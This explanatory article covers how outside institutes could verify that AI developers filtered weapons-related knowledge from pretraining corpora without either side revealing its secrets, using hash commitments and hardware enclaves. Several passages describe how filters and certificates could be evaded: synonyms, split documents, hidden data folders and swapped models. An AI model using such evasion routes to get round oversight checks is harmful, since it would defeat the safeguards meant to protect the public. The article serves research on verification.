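# Proving that a hazard filter was applied to training data while the data and the criteria stay secret

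## Hazard filters and the two secrets around them

A large language model acquires most of its factual knowledge in pretraining, when its developer trains it on hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens (words and fragments of words). The developer gathers this text, called the corpus, from web crawls, scientific papers, code and licensed collections. A small part of any such corpus bears on how to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. A developer that does not want its model to have that knowledge can delete the relevant documents before training begins. The procedure that deletes them is a hazard filter, and its criteria are whatever determines which documents count as hazardous, such as a list of terms, a written rubric or a program that scores text.

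Several developers say they run hazard filters, but nobody outside these companies can confirm it. If an institute (a regulator, a national AI safety institute or a similar outside body) asks to read the corpus, the developer will refuse for commercial and legal reasons. If the institute instead gives the developer its own criteria to apply, a private company then holds a careful description of which knowledge is dangerous, and the institute no longer controls it.

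One proposed way around this deadlock is for the institute to supply a classifier, a program that scores documents for hazard, in a form the developer cannot inspect. The classifier runs over a corpus the institute cannot inspect, and special hardware or cryptography produces a signed record of which classifier ran on which corpus. Engineers have piloted the parts of this arrangement, but as of October 2026 nobody appears to have publicly demonstrated the whole of it on a leading model's corpus.

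### Why developers filter

The usual alternative to filtering is to train on everything and suppress the dangerous part afterwards, by teaching the model to refuse or by screening its output. This leaves the knowledge in the model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training. If the developer releases the weights for download, anyone can undo the suppression with a little more training. Much less can be recovered from a model that was never trained on the material.

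According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), filtering is an effective mitigation against some undesired capabilities, and it seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. However, large corpora are expensive to filter, filters make errors, and deletion can lower the quality of the remaining data. Some evidence suggests that the benefit grows with model size. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models across two orders of magnitude in size. The largest filtered model performed on medical text like an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less compute. Deleting individual tokens also gave a better trade-off between removing medical ability and keeping other abilities than deleting whole documents, though document filters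 are still more common.

### Two published filters

The most fully documented hazard filter comes from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, working with the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained a family of 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on about 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of material richer in science, a stage they call annealing. The web text came to some 410 million documents, too many for people to read, so they built a two-stage filter.

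The first stage is a list of 6,178 terms. To make it, the researchers had a language model extract scientific keywords from 15,231 papers that experts had labelled as close to bioweapons knowledge, then check that each keyword on its own was relevant to biological risk. They then dropped terms that appeared too often in ordinary biology. Any document with two or more listed terms goes on to the second stage, a small text classifier called ModernBERT that they had trained on about 198,000 labelled documents. The classifier scores each chunk of a document, and the filter removes the document if any chunk scores over the limit. The two stages together used less than one percent as much computation as training.

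A filter's precision and recall depend on its threshold, the score above which it deletes a document. Suppose a corpus of 10,000 documents contains 100 hazardous ones, and a classifier gives every document a score between 0 and 1. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter deletes 80 documents, 60 of them hazardous. Its precision, the share of deletions that were correct, is 60/80, or 75 percent. Its recall, the share of hazardous documents that it caught, is 60/100, or 60 percent. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 makes the filter delete 380 documents, 95 of them hazardous. Recall rises to 95 percent, but precision falls to 25 percent, because the filter deletes another 265 harmless documents to catch 35 more hazardous ones. Low precision hurts the developer, who loses harmless documents, and low recall hurts the public, so the threshold is as much a part of the criteria as the classifier is.

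O'Brien and colleagues preferred deleting too much to deleting too little. On their test documents, the term list alone had a recall of about 98 percent and a precision of 58 percent, or 44 percent once they added web documents to the test. They set the classifier's threshold at 0.0105, so that it deleted documents that even slightly resembled the labelled papers. In one variant they raised the threshold to 0.5, which cut the share of web documents removed to 0.94 percent, compared with 8.42 percent for the term list alone. If the classifier was right at that setting, about eight in nine of the documents the list flagged were harmless.

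The researchers measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of biology that is related to weapons work but not dangerous itself. Language models can often guess the answers from the wording of the options, so the researchers kept only questions that were hard to guess this way. They also ran a cloze version, in which the model never sees the options side by side. Random guessing scores 25 percent. They measured general ability as the average score on four standard tests of knowledge and comprehension.

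| Filter | Web documents removed | Annealing documents removed | Hazard test, multiple choice | Hazard test, cloze | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 42.97% | 36.34% | 56.05% |
| Term list in both stages of training | 8.42% | 9.36% | 35.37% | 24.44% | 55.53% |
| Term list for web text; list and classifier for annealing | 8.42% | 4.96% | 33.99% | 26.77% | 57.88% |

On the cloze test the filtered models were at or near chance, and on multiple choice they kept roughly half of their margin over guessing. General ability hardly changed. The gain in the last row comes mostly from a single reading-comprehension test and deserves little weight. More strikingly, the filtered models still scored below the unfiltered one after tampering that consisted of 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the material the filter had removed. But when the researchers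 put the relevant abstract into the prompt, filtered models answered nearly as well as the baseline, so a model with a search tool can make up for the missing knowledge.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its own smaller account in the same month. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compares six ways of detecting content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, from a list of names to a large model with written instructions. The researchers scored the methods by F1, which combines precision and recall into one number and reaches 1 only when both are perfect. The large model scored highest, at 0.96, but was too expensive to run over a whole corpus, so they chose a much smaller model, trained on labelled examples, which scored 0.94.

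With a threshold of 0.939, this filter cut accuracy on the WMDP questions from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing gives 25 percent, so the margin over chance shrank from 8.7 points to 5.8, the 33 percent relative reduction that Anthropic reports. Tests of general knowledge, science, code, mathematics and prose showed no significant loss. Chen and colleagues do not give the share of the corpus that the filter removed, so it is hard to judge whether the reduction was worth the lost data. The unfiltered model was also barely better than guessing. Neither study shows how much a filter would reduce the accuracy of a model that answers most such questions correctly.

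The researchers in the Anthropic study had no labelled documents, so they generated some with a language model. The large model with written instructions was the best detector on those synthetic documents, but when they added it as a second check on the real corpus, the filter slightly increased hazardous knowledge instead of reducing it. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. They also read samples of the flagged text to see whether the filter was catching the right things. An outside institute that is not allowed to see the corpus has to tune its classifier on other text and cannot read samples of what it flags.

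Anthropic has since become somewhat less enthusiastic about filtering. *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* (2026) calls it "a blunt instrument" because it yields one model with fixed abilities, so a vetted virology laboratory would need a second model trained separately. The post describes an experimental alternative that confines dangerous knowledge to modules the developer can delete. Anthropic has not applied this alternative to any production model. Anthropic also concedes that some dangerous knowledge may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate the two cleanly.

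### What developers disclose

OpenAI's model card for *gpt-oss*, the open-weight models it released in August 2025, is among the more specific disclosures. OpenAI wrote that it had filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing the filters from its earlier model GPT-4o. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), a companion paper from the company, gives one of the few published figures, reporting that OpenAI downsampled several biology-related datasets by a factor of about two. The company did not explain there which half it kept or why.

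Later descriptions are vaguer. OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card describes "rigorous filtering" and safety classifiers that help keep out harmful or sensitive content. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content*, from September 2026, lists "quality filtering, deduplication, and safety filtering before training" among the steps for public datasets. Anthropic's Transparency Hub mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods" for Claude Sonnet 5.5, released the same month. O'Brien and colleagues surveyed frontier developers' statements in 2025 and found none with precise details of what the developer had filtered, how, how much, or how it had judged the outcome. In their own experiments, one filter deleted nine times as much of the web text as another, and a developer could truthfully describe either as safety filtering.

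Stella Biderman, who heads EleutherAI and worked on *Deep Ignorance*, said in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), "They could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it."

A developer may also believe in good faith that its filter ran when it did not. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports on a lapse that Anthropic itself disclosed. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on any traffic through its human-feedback platforms, where some 50,000 people generated about 133 million exchanges. Anthropic believed the classifiers were running. They screen conversations, not pretraining data, but one misconfigured data pipeline could cause the same failure in a hazard filter.

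An outsider can learn only so much by testing the finished model. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful topics. The two methods did about equally well when the models were only questioned, so an outsider cannot tell from good behaviour under questioning which one the developer used. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia text undid circuit breaking but not filtering. However, that test requires the weights, which most leading developers do not release. Even if a model passed, the test would show only that it lacks certain knowledge, which could result from a corpus with little biology as easily as from a filter.

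### The developer's secret and the institute's secret

The developer has a trade-secret interest in its corpus. Anyone who read it would learn where the developer found its text and in what proportions it mixed the sources, which competitors would pay to know. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* blog post gives competition and the risk of copyright litigation as the reasons companies keep their pretraining methods secret. Some corpora also contain user data from a company's other services, which data-protection law may forbid the developer to share with anyone.

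The institute's interest in secrecy concerns an information hazard, a risk that arises from the spread of true information. A list of filter terms drawn from hazardous papers would help someone find those papers. A trained classifier would be more useful to a malicious person, who could run it over the open scientific literature and sort millions of papers by how dangerous they are. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the attacker's bottleneck in the tampering experiments would be good data. They cite a cost of over $200,000 for making the WMDP datasets and tests, which cover only harmless proxies for hazardous knowledge. Leaked criteria would lower the cost of finding dangerous papers, and therefore the cost of the attack that filtering is meant to make expensive.

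The criteria also help anyone who wants to avoid detection. If a document goes to the classifier when it contains two listed terms, using a synonym or splitting the document into shorter pieces can keep it from being checked. A developer reluctant to lose valuable biology text could do this, or could adjust its corpus until it passed. An outsider who wanted dangerous text to end up in a model could avoid the listed terms when writing it.

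An institute gains little by hiding a list of textbook virology from the large developers, which already have their own filters for weapons knowledge and the staff to build them. EleutherAI could be fairly open about its filter because the knowledge it targeted was a proxy, though O'Brien and colleagues still withheld the documents that the filter removed. The case for secrecy is much stronger where the criteria draw on classified material, as may happen with nuclear weapons, for which a US agency has already helped Anthropic build a classifier. The worry about evasion applies in every domain, because it depends on what the developer knows about the test.

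### Whose secret is better protected

Conflicts like this are common when an outsider examines a proprietary AI system. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) define them in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*. A model owner M and an evaluator E each have a private set, P_M and P_E, of things they want to keep from the other, and a required set, R_M and R_E, of things they need from the other. There is a privacy problem if something in P_M is also in R_E, or something in P_E is also in R_M, and the problem is mutual if both overlaps exist. Bucknall et al. observe that training data is among the more contentious items, because owners have commercial, legal and ethical reasons to withhold it and auditing it requires some form of access.

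Bucknall and colleagues argue that evaluators are less well protected than developers. Outside tests usually run through an interface hosted by the developer, who could record every question. Some companies offer not to retain the data, but evaluators have no clear way to verify this. For this reason, the makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set of problems and withheld their fully private set. Evaluators also have little bargaining power, since they depend on voluntary agreements and a developer who dislikes their terms can walk away. Most of the technical proposals also favor the developer. Bucknall and colleagues review several, including two based on zero-knowledge proofs (proofs about hidden data that reveal nothing beyond the result), and find that these protect the developer's model but assume that the developer sees the whole audit.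 One proposal requires the developer to read and approve the evaluator's code before it runs.

The paper uses Volkswagen to explain why evaluators should want privacy. The company's cars carried software that recognised the official emissions test from signs such as steering wheel position and speed, and then changed how the emission controls behaved. This would have been harder if Volkswagen had known less about the test procedure. Secrecy matters more for a hazard filter in one respect that the paper does not discuss. An evaluator can replace leaked test questions, at some expense, but an institute whose criteria leak cannot change which pathogens are dangerous.

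Bucknall and colleagues answer two objections to their position. The first is that the public should be able to scrutinise evaluators, whose tests may be bad. They accept this concern and suggest accrediting evaluators, or matching secrecy to the sensitivity of the subject so that only tests bearing on national security stay private. The second is that developers who know the method can help. After one outside audit, Anthropic staff wrote that they could have made it more successful had they known more about the approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that evaluators could get much of that benefit from deeper access to the system, though they would have to rediscover some things the developer already knew. The first objection seems harder to answer for hazard criteria. A developer who loses a twentieth of its scientific text to a classifier it may not inspect has a fair complaint if the classifier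 is poor, and accrediting the institute would not restore the lost text.

In their definition, Bucknall and colleagues count assurances as information, alongside facts and files. An institute that wants to know whether a filter ran may therefore need only a trustworthy assurance about the corpus, not the corpus itself. Similarly, a developer may be able to accept a classifier it cannot read if it has an assurance that the classifier only scores documents.

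## What exactly is proved, and the steps of one run

An institute that may not read a corpus needs a precise claim about it that someone can prove. Let D be the developer's corpus and f the institute's classifier, which gives every document d a score f(d). The institute also sets a threshold t. The filter deletes each document that scores t or more, so the filtered corpus is

D′ = {d in D : f(d) < t}

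Each side keeps its files secret and publishes only a commitment, a short cryptographic value that fixes a file's content without revealing it. One commitment covers the dataset D, and another covers the scoring function f and threshold t. The claim is that a third commitment is to a corpus containing exactly the documents d in D with f(d) below t. The certificate is the final signed record or proof linking the three commitments.

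The word "exactly" protects both sides. The institute wants to know that no flagged document stayed in and that nobody added new documents, and the developer wants to know that it lost only what the classifier flagged.

The function f must include the chunking and the number format as well as the classifier's weights, and the two sides must fix all three. If the classifier scores documents chunk by chunk, as in O'Brien and colleagues' filter, a developer who chose where to split them could weaken the filter without changing the weights. The number format must be fixed because graphics processors can return slightly different results for the same calculation. With a threshold of 0.0105, a document might score 0.01049 on one machine and 0.01051 on another.

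*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) groups existing cryptographic proofs about AI by whether they certify the output of a committed model, individual steps of a training run, or a property of the training as a whole. The claim about a hazard filter concerns a model's output, with the classifier as the model and the corpus as its input, and does not cover training.

### Commitments and hash trees

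Most commitments rest on a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string, typically of 32 bytes. Changing one comma in the file changes the whole string, and nobody knows a feasible way to find two files with the same string. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025) write in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* that a commitment must be binding, so that whoever made it cannot later open it to a different value, and hiding, so that it reveals nothing about the content.

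A bare hash is binding, but it does not always hide what was hashed. If the institute committed to its threshold by hashing the number 0.0105, the developer could hash all 10,001 four-decimal numbers from 0 to 1 and see which one matched. Anyone with a copy of a novel could likewise hash it and look for a match among the hashes of the developer's documents. The usual remedy is to add a long random number, called a salt, to each file before hashing it and to keep the salt secret.

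The developer commits to the corpus with a hash tree, which lets someone check one document without having all the others. A single hash of the whole corpus would also fix its content, but checking any document against it would require the entire corpus. Suppose a corpus has four documents. The developer hashes each one with its salt to get h1, h2, h3 and h4, hashes these in pairs to get h12 and h34, and hashes that pair to get the root, which is published as the commitment. To prove that the third document is in the corpus, the developer shows that document and its salt along with h4 and h12. The checker computes h3, then h34, then the root, and compares it with the published one.

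For a billion documents, the tree has 30 levels, so the proof for one document needs 30 hashes, or just under a kilobyte. A flat list of hashes would take 32 gigabytes. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) suggests a hash tree for a related purpose, so that a developer proving what it trained on can reveal only the data the checker needs.

The certificate has to show that the run used actual files matching the commitments. Proving only that such files exist would be worthless. Many possible files share any given hash, so for almost any commitment some corpus, probably gibberish, would make the claim true. Balan and colleagues illustrate the point with SHA-256, a standard hash function with 256-bit outputs. Some pair of 257-bit inputs must share an output, but nobody can name such a pair.

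### Who would attack what

The developer has a motive to fake the result. It could give the classifier a clean copy of the corpus and train on the original, swap in a classifier that flags nothing, raise the threshold, leave out some files or present last year's certificate. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), a proposal for monitoring large training runs, calls such a party a covert adversary, one that may gain from breaking a rule but will do so only if it can still appear compliant. A proof does not have to be perfect to stop a covert adversary. Choi and colleagues require only that the checker accept honest records and reject false ones with high probability.

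The institute threatens the secrecy of the corpus. It should learn only the outputs that both sides agreed on, such as the number of deletions. However, the institute wrote the classifier, and the developer cannot read it. The institute could train the classifier to flag articles from one publisher, and the number of deletions would show roughly how many of those articles the developer had. A curious employee of the institute or an intruder in its network could do the same.

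The developer threatens the secrecy of the criteria, especially because it chose the documents and usually owns the machines. It should learn nothing about f and t beyond what the agreed outputs reveal. Penalties deter the developer from learning more than that less well than they deter it from faking a certificate. A regulator that discovers a fake certificate a year later can impose a fine and demand a new run. If the developer's staff have copied the classifier, a fine will not make it secret again, and the institute may never find out.

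Third parties, such as other governments or the developer's customers, should also be able to check the certificate. The developer and the institute may be on the same side, since a government might want its leading AI company to look careful. The institute could also disown a genuine certificate after a quarrel. Some cryptographic protocols convince only the party that took part in them, because that party could have invented the whole record. To convince outsiders, the certificate has to be something the developer and the institute could not have produced, even together, without running the classifier.

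### One run from start to finish

In this invented example, a developer has a corpus of one billion documents of about 1,000 tokens each, and one document in 10,000 is hazardous. The institute's classifier flags 95 percent of the hazardous documents (its recall) and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate).

The corpus contains 100,000 hazardous documents and 999.9 million harmless ones. The classifier flags 95,000 of the hazardous documents and misses 5,000. It also flags 0.1 percent of the harmless documents, or 999,900, for a total of 1,094,900. More than nine in ten flagged documents are harmless, despite the low false-positive rate, because harmless documents are so much more common. The missed documents contain about 5 million tokens, a sixtieth of the number O'Brien and colleagues used in their tampering experiments.

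The run begins with two commitments. The developer builds a hash tree over its billion documents and publishes the root, and the institute publishes a salted hash of the classifier and threshold. Both should publish before learning anything about the other's file, so that the developer cannot fit the corpus to the classifier and the institute cannot aim the classifier at something other than hazards. If the institute reuses one commitment for several developers, outsiders can also see that it applied the same criteria to all of them.

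The two sides then agree on the code and the outputs. The program loads both files, applies the classifier and releases the result. It contains neither secret, so both sides can read it, compile it and record its hash. They also list everything that may leave the program. For this run, the developer will get the filtered corpus and the institute will get the number of deletions. This list deserves the most careful negotiation, because a promise that each side learns "nothing more" is meaningless unless the permitted outputs are specified.

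Next, both sides load their files into the program, which has to run where neither can watch it. One option is an enclave, a hardware-isolated part of a processor designed to keep the machine's owner from reading its memory. The processor signs an attestation, a statement that identifies the enclave's software by its hash, called the measurement. If the measurement matches the agreed code, the institute sends the classifier, encrypted so that only the enclave can read it. It also sends a fresh random number so that the developer cannot reuse the result of an old run. The developer then loads its documents, roughly four terabytes of text.

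The program scores the corpus one document at a time. It hashes each document d, adds the hash to the tree it is rebuilding, computes f(d) and compares the score with t. At the end, it stops without a result if the rebuilt root differs from the published one. This prevents the developer from committing to one corpus and submitting another. The program needs to store only about one hash per level of the tree, and many machines can work at once, each on its own branch.

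The program then releases the agreed outputs. While scoring, it also built a second tree from the documents it kept, so it can release the filtered corpus with a new root. A developer who sees an unwelcome result might cut the connection and try again. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) addresses the same problem in a system for recording training runs. Its checker registers one attempt for each random number and treats an abandoned run as a failure.

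The program also signs a record that contains the root of D, the commitment to f and t, the root of D′, the number of deletions, the measurement and the random number. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a similar chain of signatures for running a language model on several parties' private data. A separate signature covers the hash of each private input, and a later one covers those signatures, the signed model and the output. Tampering with the model or an input invalidates the final signature.

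Anyone can now verify the certificate. The checker confirms the signature, then compares the measurement with the public code, the classifier's commitment with the one the institute published, and the random number with the institute's register. Last, the checker compares the root of D′ with the one the developer gives for its training data. A laptop can do this in moments, without the corpus or the classifier. Cryptographic versions replace the enclave with calculations on hidden or encrypted data, but the order of the steps stays much the same.

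### Removal runs and checking runs

The example above is a removal run, in which the classifier deletes the flagged documents and the developer receives the rest. In a checking run, the developer first filters the corpus with any tools it likes and commits to the result. The institute's classifier then scores the filtered corpus, and the program outputs only the number of flagged documents, or only whether that number is below an agreed limit.

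A removal run supports the stronger claim because the certificate covers the filtering itself, so the institute does not have to rely on the developer's own filter. However, the developer loses about a million harmless documents, roughly a billion tokens, and cannot contest the deletions. The institute also loses some secrecy, because the developer can compare the corpus before and after the run to get a complete list of what the classifier flagged.

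A checking run reveals much less about the criteria and doesn't change the developer's data pipeline. An institute can also ask for one after training, provided the developer committed to the corpus beforehand. But the count is hard to interpret, because the classifier will flag a million documents by mistake even in a perfectly clean corpus. The following counts all use the example corpus.

| Corpus submitted for checking | False-positive rate | Hazardous documents remaining | Documents flagged |
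|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0.10% | 100,000 | 1,094,900 |
| Half of the hazardous documents removed | 0.10% | 50,000 | 1,047,400 |
| All hazardous documents removed | 0.10% | 0 | 999,900 |
| All hazardous documents removed, more ordinary biology in the rest | 0.11% | 0 | 1,099,890 |

The clean corpus in the last row looks worse than the unfiltered one because a false-positive rate a tenth higher than expected adds more flagged documents than all the hazardous material does. The institute cannot measure that rate because it is not allowed to read the corpus.

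A stricter threshold helps. If the institute raises t for the checking run until recall falls to 60 percent and the false-positive rate to 0.001 percent, an unfiltered corpus would produce about 70,000 flags and a clean one about 10,000. With a limit of 20,000 flags, a clean corpus would pass even if the false-positive rate were nearly double the expected rate. However, at the expected rate, a corpus that still contained about 16,000 hazardous documents would also pass. A checking run can therefore expose a developer that did not filter or filtered badly, but it cannot distinguish a good filter from an excellent one.

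Repeating a removal run as a checking run with the same classifier and threshold does not help either. The count would be zero, but the 5,000 missed documents would still be in the corpus. An institute that wants independent evidence about its own filter needs a second classifier that makes different mistakes.

Checking runs seem better for large developers with competent filters of their own, particularly when the criteria are sensitive. Removal runs make more sense for a developer that has no good filter, or whose filter the institute has reason to distrust.

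### What a valid certificate leaves open

The developer chooses which data to commit to, so it could move the 100,000 hazardous documents to a separate folder, commit to the rest, obtain a valid certificate and then train on both. The folder would make up 0.01 percent of the training text. Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023) face a similar problem in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, which proposes a public body to license training data. They want to verify three things that a certificate for a hazard filter does not prove: that a developer used the licensed data, that it used no other data, and that the model it deploys is the one the inspectors checked.

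Even an honest developer may break the link between the certificate and the training run, because developers usually remove duplicates, convert the text to tokens and mix sources between filtering and training. Each of these steps changes the files and therefore the root. Balan and colleagues propose a pipeline in which every step must use the committed output of the previous one. In 2025 they knew of no complete implementation, and they singled out the processing of raw data into a training set as a stage that existing pipelines could not fully verify. The simplest remedy is to run the hazard filter last, or to have the certified program do the other processing as well.

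Training continues after pretraining, on smaller datasets that may be more concentrated. A developer could obtain a separate certificate for each fixed dataset. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a proof for training a small add-on to the model. The proof ties every update to a committed dataset, and the check fails if the developer swaps in a sample that the agreed policy does not allow. Reinforcement learning is harder to cover because the model generates much of the text during training, so the developer cannot commit to it in advance.

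The released model may also differ from the one trained on the certified corpus. A developer could pass every check on one model, secretly train it further on other data and deploy that version. Chan and colleagues suggest giving a hash of the final weights to the cloud provider, which would refuse to run any other model. This does not work for developers with their own data centers. Chan and colleagues concede that an inspector can do little if only the developer holds the weights.

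Two methods aim to link a model to its training data. In the "proof-of-training-data" that Choi and colleagues propose, the developer gives a checker its data, code and intermediate versions of the model. The checker tests whether each version has memorized the data that supposedly came just before it, and retrains a few suspicious segments. The tests use as little as 1.3 percent of the original computation, but they miss small additions, and the checker has to see the data. Liu and Sharma's system, from September 2026, instead keeps a signed log with fingerprints of the data and weights at every update, and replays a random sample of updates. Training a model with 2 billion parameters this way took at most 1.19 times as long. The system's security depends on the trainer being unable to alter an obfuscated program on its own machines, and on the share of updates replayed. If the program replays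 1 percent of updates, a developer that packs the 100 million tokens from the hazardous folder into 100 updates has about a 37 percent chance that none of them is replayed.

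## Running the classifier in attested hardware

An enclave runs ordinary software at close to ordinary speed, so it is the most practical place to run a confidential classifier today. Companies and government institutes have used enclaves to test AI models without showing each other the model or the test, and university researchers have used them to certify facts about training data. A hazard filter needs both capabilities, because the data and the criteria must stay secret while the enclave certifies that the filter was applied.

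### How an enclave works

The owner of an ordinary computer can read everything in its memory and can lie to a remote user about which program it ran. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) explains how an enclave guards against both. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to derive a private key for signing statements. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. This assumes that the manufacturer is honest and careful with its keys, and that nobody with physical access defeats the hardware.

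Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate key, encrypts the enclave's memory with it, and destroys the key when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave encrypts whatever goes to disk. A classifier could therefore stay secret on a machine that the developer owns, as long as the software inside the enclave does not leak it.

That software includes much more than the program that scores documents. Older enclaves, such as Intel's SGX, isolate a single application, while newer ones, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, isolate a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. These can run standard machine-learning software without a rewrite, but a flaw in any layer, from the firmware up, can expose the secrets. For example, if the operating system allows remote login, an administrator could log in and change the code after the institute has checked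 the enclave. The operating system inside an enclave therefore must not support remote login, a keyboard or a screen, and the applications must have few or no ways to send messages out.

An outsider can check all these layers because each one hashes the next before starting it, and the chip signs a report containing the hashes. The institute sends the classifier only after checking every hash, so those hashes do not cover it. The program has to hash the classifier separately and compare the result with the institute's published commitment.

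The signed report also contains the institute's random number, which shows that the report is fresh, and a public key that the enclave created when it started. The institute encrypts the classifier with that key. Without this step, the developer could show the institute a genuine report from an honest enclave and receive the classifier on a different machine. The report also has a field for the program's own data, where a filter program would put a hash of the certificate's contents so that the chip's signature covers them.

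A measurement is a string of characters that, on its own, shows that an enclave is running the same software as last time, but not what that software does. To learn that, the institute needs the source code and a way to confirm that this code produced the measurement. Ordinary software rarely allows this, because compiling the same code twice can give slightly different files. In a reproducible build, the same source always gives exactly the same file, so the institute, the developer or any outsider can rebuild the software and compute the measurement independently. Trask and colleagues point out that a single honest person who gets a different value is enough to expose a substitution.

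The lowest layers, such as the code built into the processor, are secret, and nobody outside the manufacturer can rebuild them. However, every customer's chip runs the same versions, so the operator of one machine cannot alter them to attack a particular user. The chip's signing key depends on the version, and an institute can reject a chip whose firmware has a known weakness.

A sizable classifier runs faster on a graphics processor (GPU), which needs protection too. Recent NVIDIA chips can start in a confidential mode, sign a report about their configuration and encrypt their traffic with the main processor. The program in the enclave must check this report before using the GPU, because the machine's owner chooses which GPU to attach.

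### Two owners and one enclave

Cloud companies sell enclaves mainly to customers who don't trust the cloud, but in a hazard filter, two users of the same enclave distrust each other. Trask and colleagues illustrate this situation with the "millionaires' problem", in which two rich people want to know who has more money without revealing their balances. One of them starts an enclave running an open program that accepts two numbers, announces which is larger, deletes everything and shuts down. Both check the enclave's measurement before sending their numbers. The person who started the enclave can switch it off, but gains no other advantage.

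This works because both parties can read the whole program. In a test of a commercial AI model, the developer may want to hide some of the code that runs the model, and the evaluator may want to hide its method of analysis. But neither should let code it can't read handle its secrets, since that code could leak them.

Trask and colleagues solve this with a list of approved functions. Neural network code consists mostly of calls to public libraries for basic operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers. These operations reveal no trade secrets and cannot send anything over a network. Each side may therefore hide parts of its code if software in the enclave confirms that those parts call only functions on the list. The other side reads the rest, along with a signed statement that the hidden parts passed the check, and approves or refuses. The list restricts where the hidden code can send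 data but not what it computes, so the code could still disguise information as part of a result that both sides agreed to release.

A hazard filter may not need hidden code. The software for running a standard text classifier is public, and the institute's secrets (the weights, the threshold and perhaps a list of terms) are all data files. The developer can also publish the code that reads its documents, or convert the documents to a standard format beforehand. Both sides could then read the whole program while keeping their inputs secret, as in the millionaires' problem.

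### The pilots of 2024 and 2026

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, ran the first trial in 2024 with staff from the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and Anthropic. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe it in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. The partners used an NVIDIA H100 GPU in a protected container on Microsoft's cloud. They substituted GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset for the institute's test. Each side also prepared fake files in the same format as its real ones, so that a researcher could write the test code without seeing the real files.

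Writing, approving and running the computation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the files into the enclave, running the model and returning the results took only 71 seconds of that, and participants spent the rest agreeing on what to run. They found the technical detail hard to follow and asked for something like the lock icon that shows a website is secure. The trial protected no real secrets, but it showed that two organisations could complete the procedure.

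On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind, OpenMined and three partners announced a test with real secrets. The partners were the Singapore AI Safety Institute; MLCommons, an industry group that makes benchmarks; and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that works on auditing AI companies. Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a commercial model whose weights it does not release. AVERI tested the model with prompts that MLCommons had never shown to any AI system, on subjects including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The Singapore institute ran its own private prompts about harmful content in the local context. Each test ran on Google's cloud, in an enclave with Intel's TDX and an H100. AVERI staff encrypted their prompts, decrypted the model's answers and graded them.

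Google's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), says that the evaluator cannot see the model's weights and Google cannot see the prompts. The technical report by Trask and colleagues is more cautious about the second claim. Gemini's software includes proprietary parts that the engineers did not have time to replace with open-source ones. AVERI could not inspect all of this code, and the software could not check all of it against the approved list. AVERI accepted the arrangement knowing this.

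Outsiders also could not reproduce the builds, because each build uses private signing keys that they do not have. Google does publish the source code and expected measurements of the operating system that ran in the enclave, and outsiders have validated its build process. Google's own service also signed and verified the attestation. Google, whose model was under test, therefore supplied the cloud, some uninspected code and the check on the enclave. The pilot is good evidence that a developer will put a commercial model into such a system, but weaker evidence that the evaluator's secret was safe from that developer.

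A hazard filter could avoid most of these problems, because the enclave doesn't have to run a Gemini-like model and the classifier can run entirely on open-source software. Trask and colleagues note in their report on the 2024 trial that anyone can run an attestation service, so the institute could check the chip's signature itself. The filter would still need an operating system that outsiders can rebuild, which is ordinary engineering work but takes time.

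### What changes when the input is a corpus

In the Gemini test, the institute's secret was a set of prompts and the developer's was a model. With a hazard filter, the institute supplies the model and the developer supplies the data, which affects where the enclave should be. The developer will want to keep several terabytes of valuable text in its own data center, and the institute will prefer a neutral cloud. The 2024 report says that either party or a third company could host the enclave, since attestation is supposed to make the host's identity irrelevant, but in practice the institute has reason to care who has physical access to the machine.

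Many enclaves can share the work of filtering a large corpus because the classifier can process each document separately, as long as each enclave passes attestation before it receives its copy of the classifier. A large AI model, by contrast, may need many GPUs working together on each answer, and Trask and colleagues describe the extension to clusters of machines as future work.

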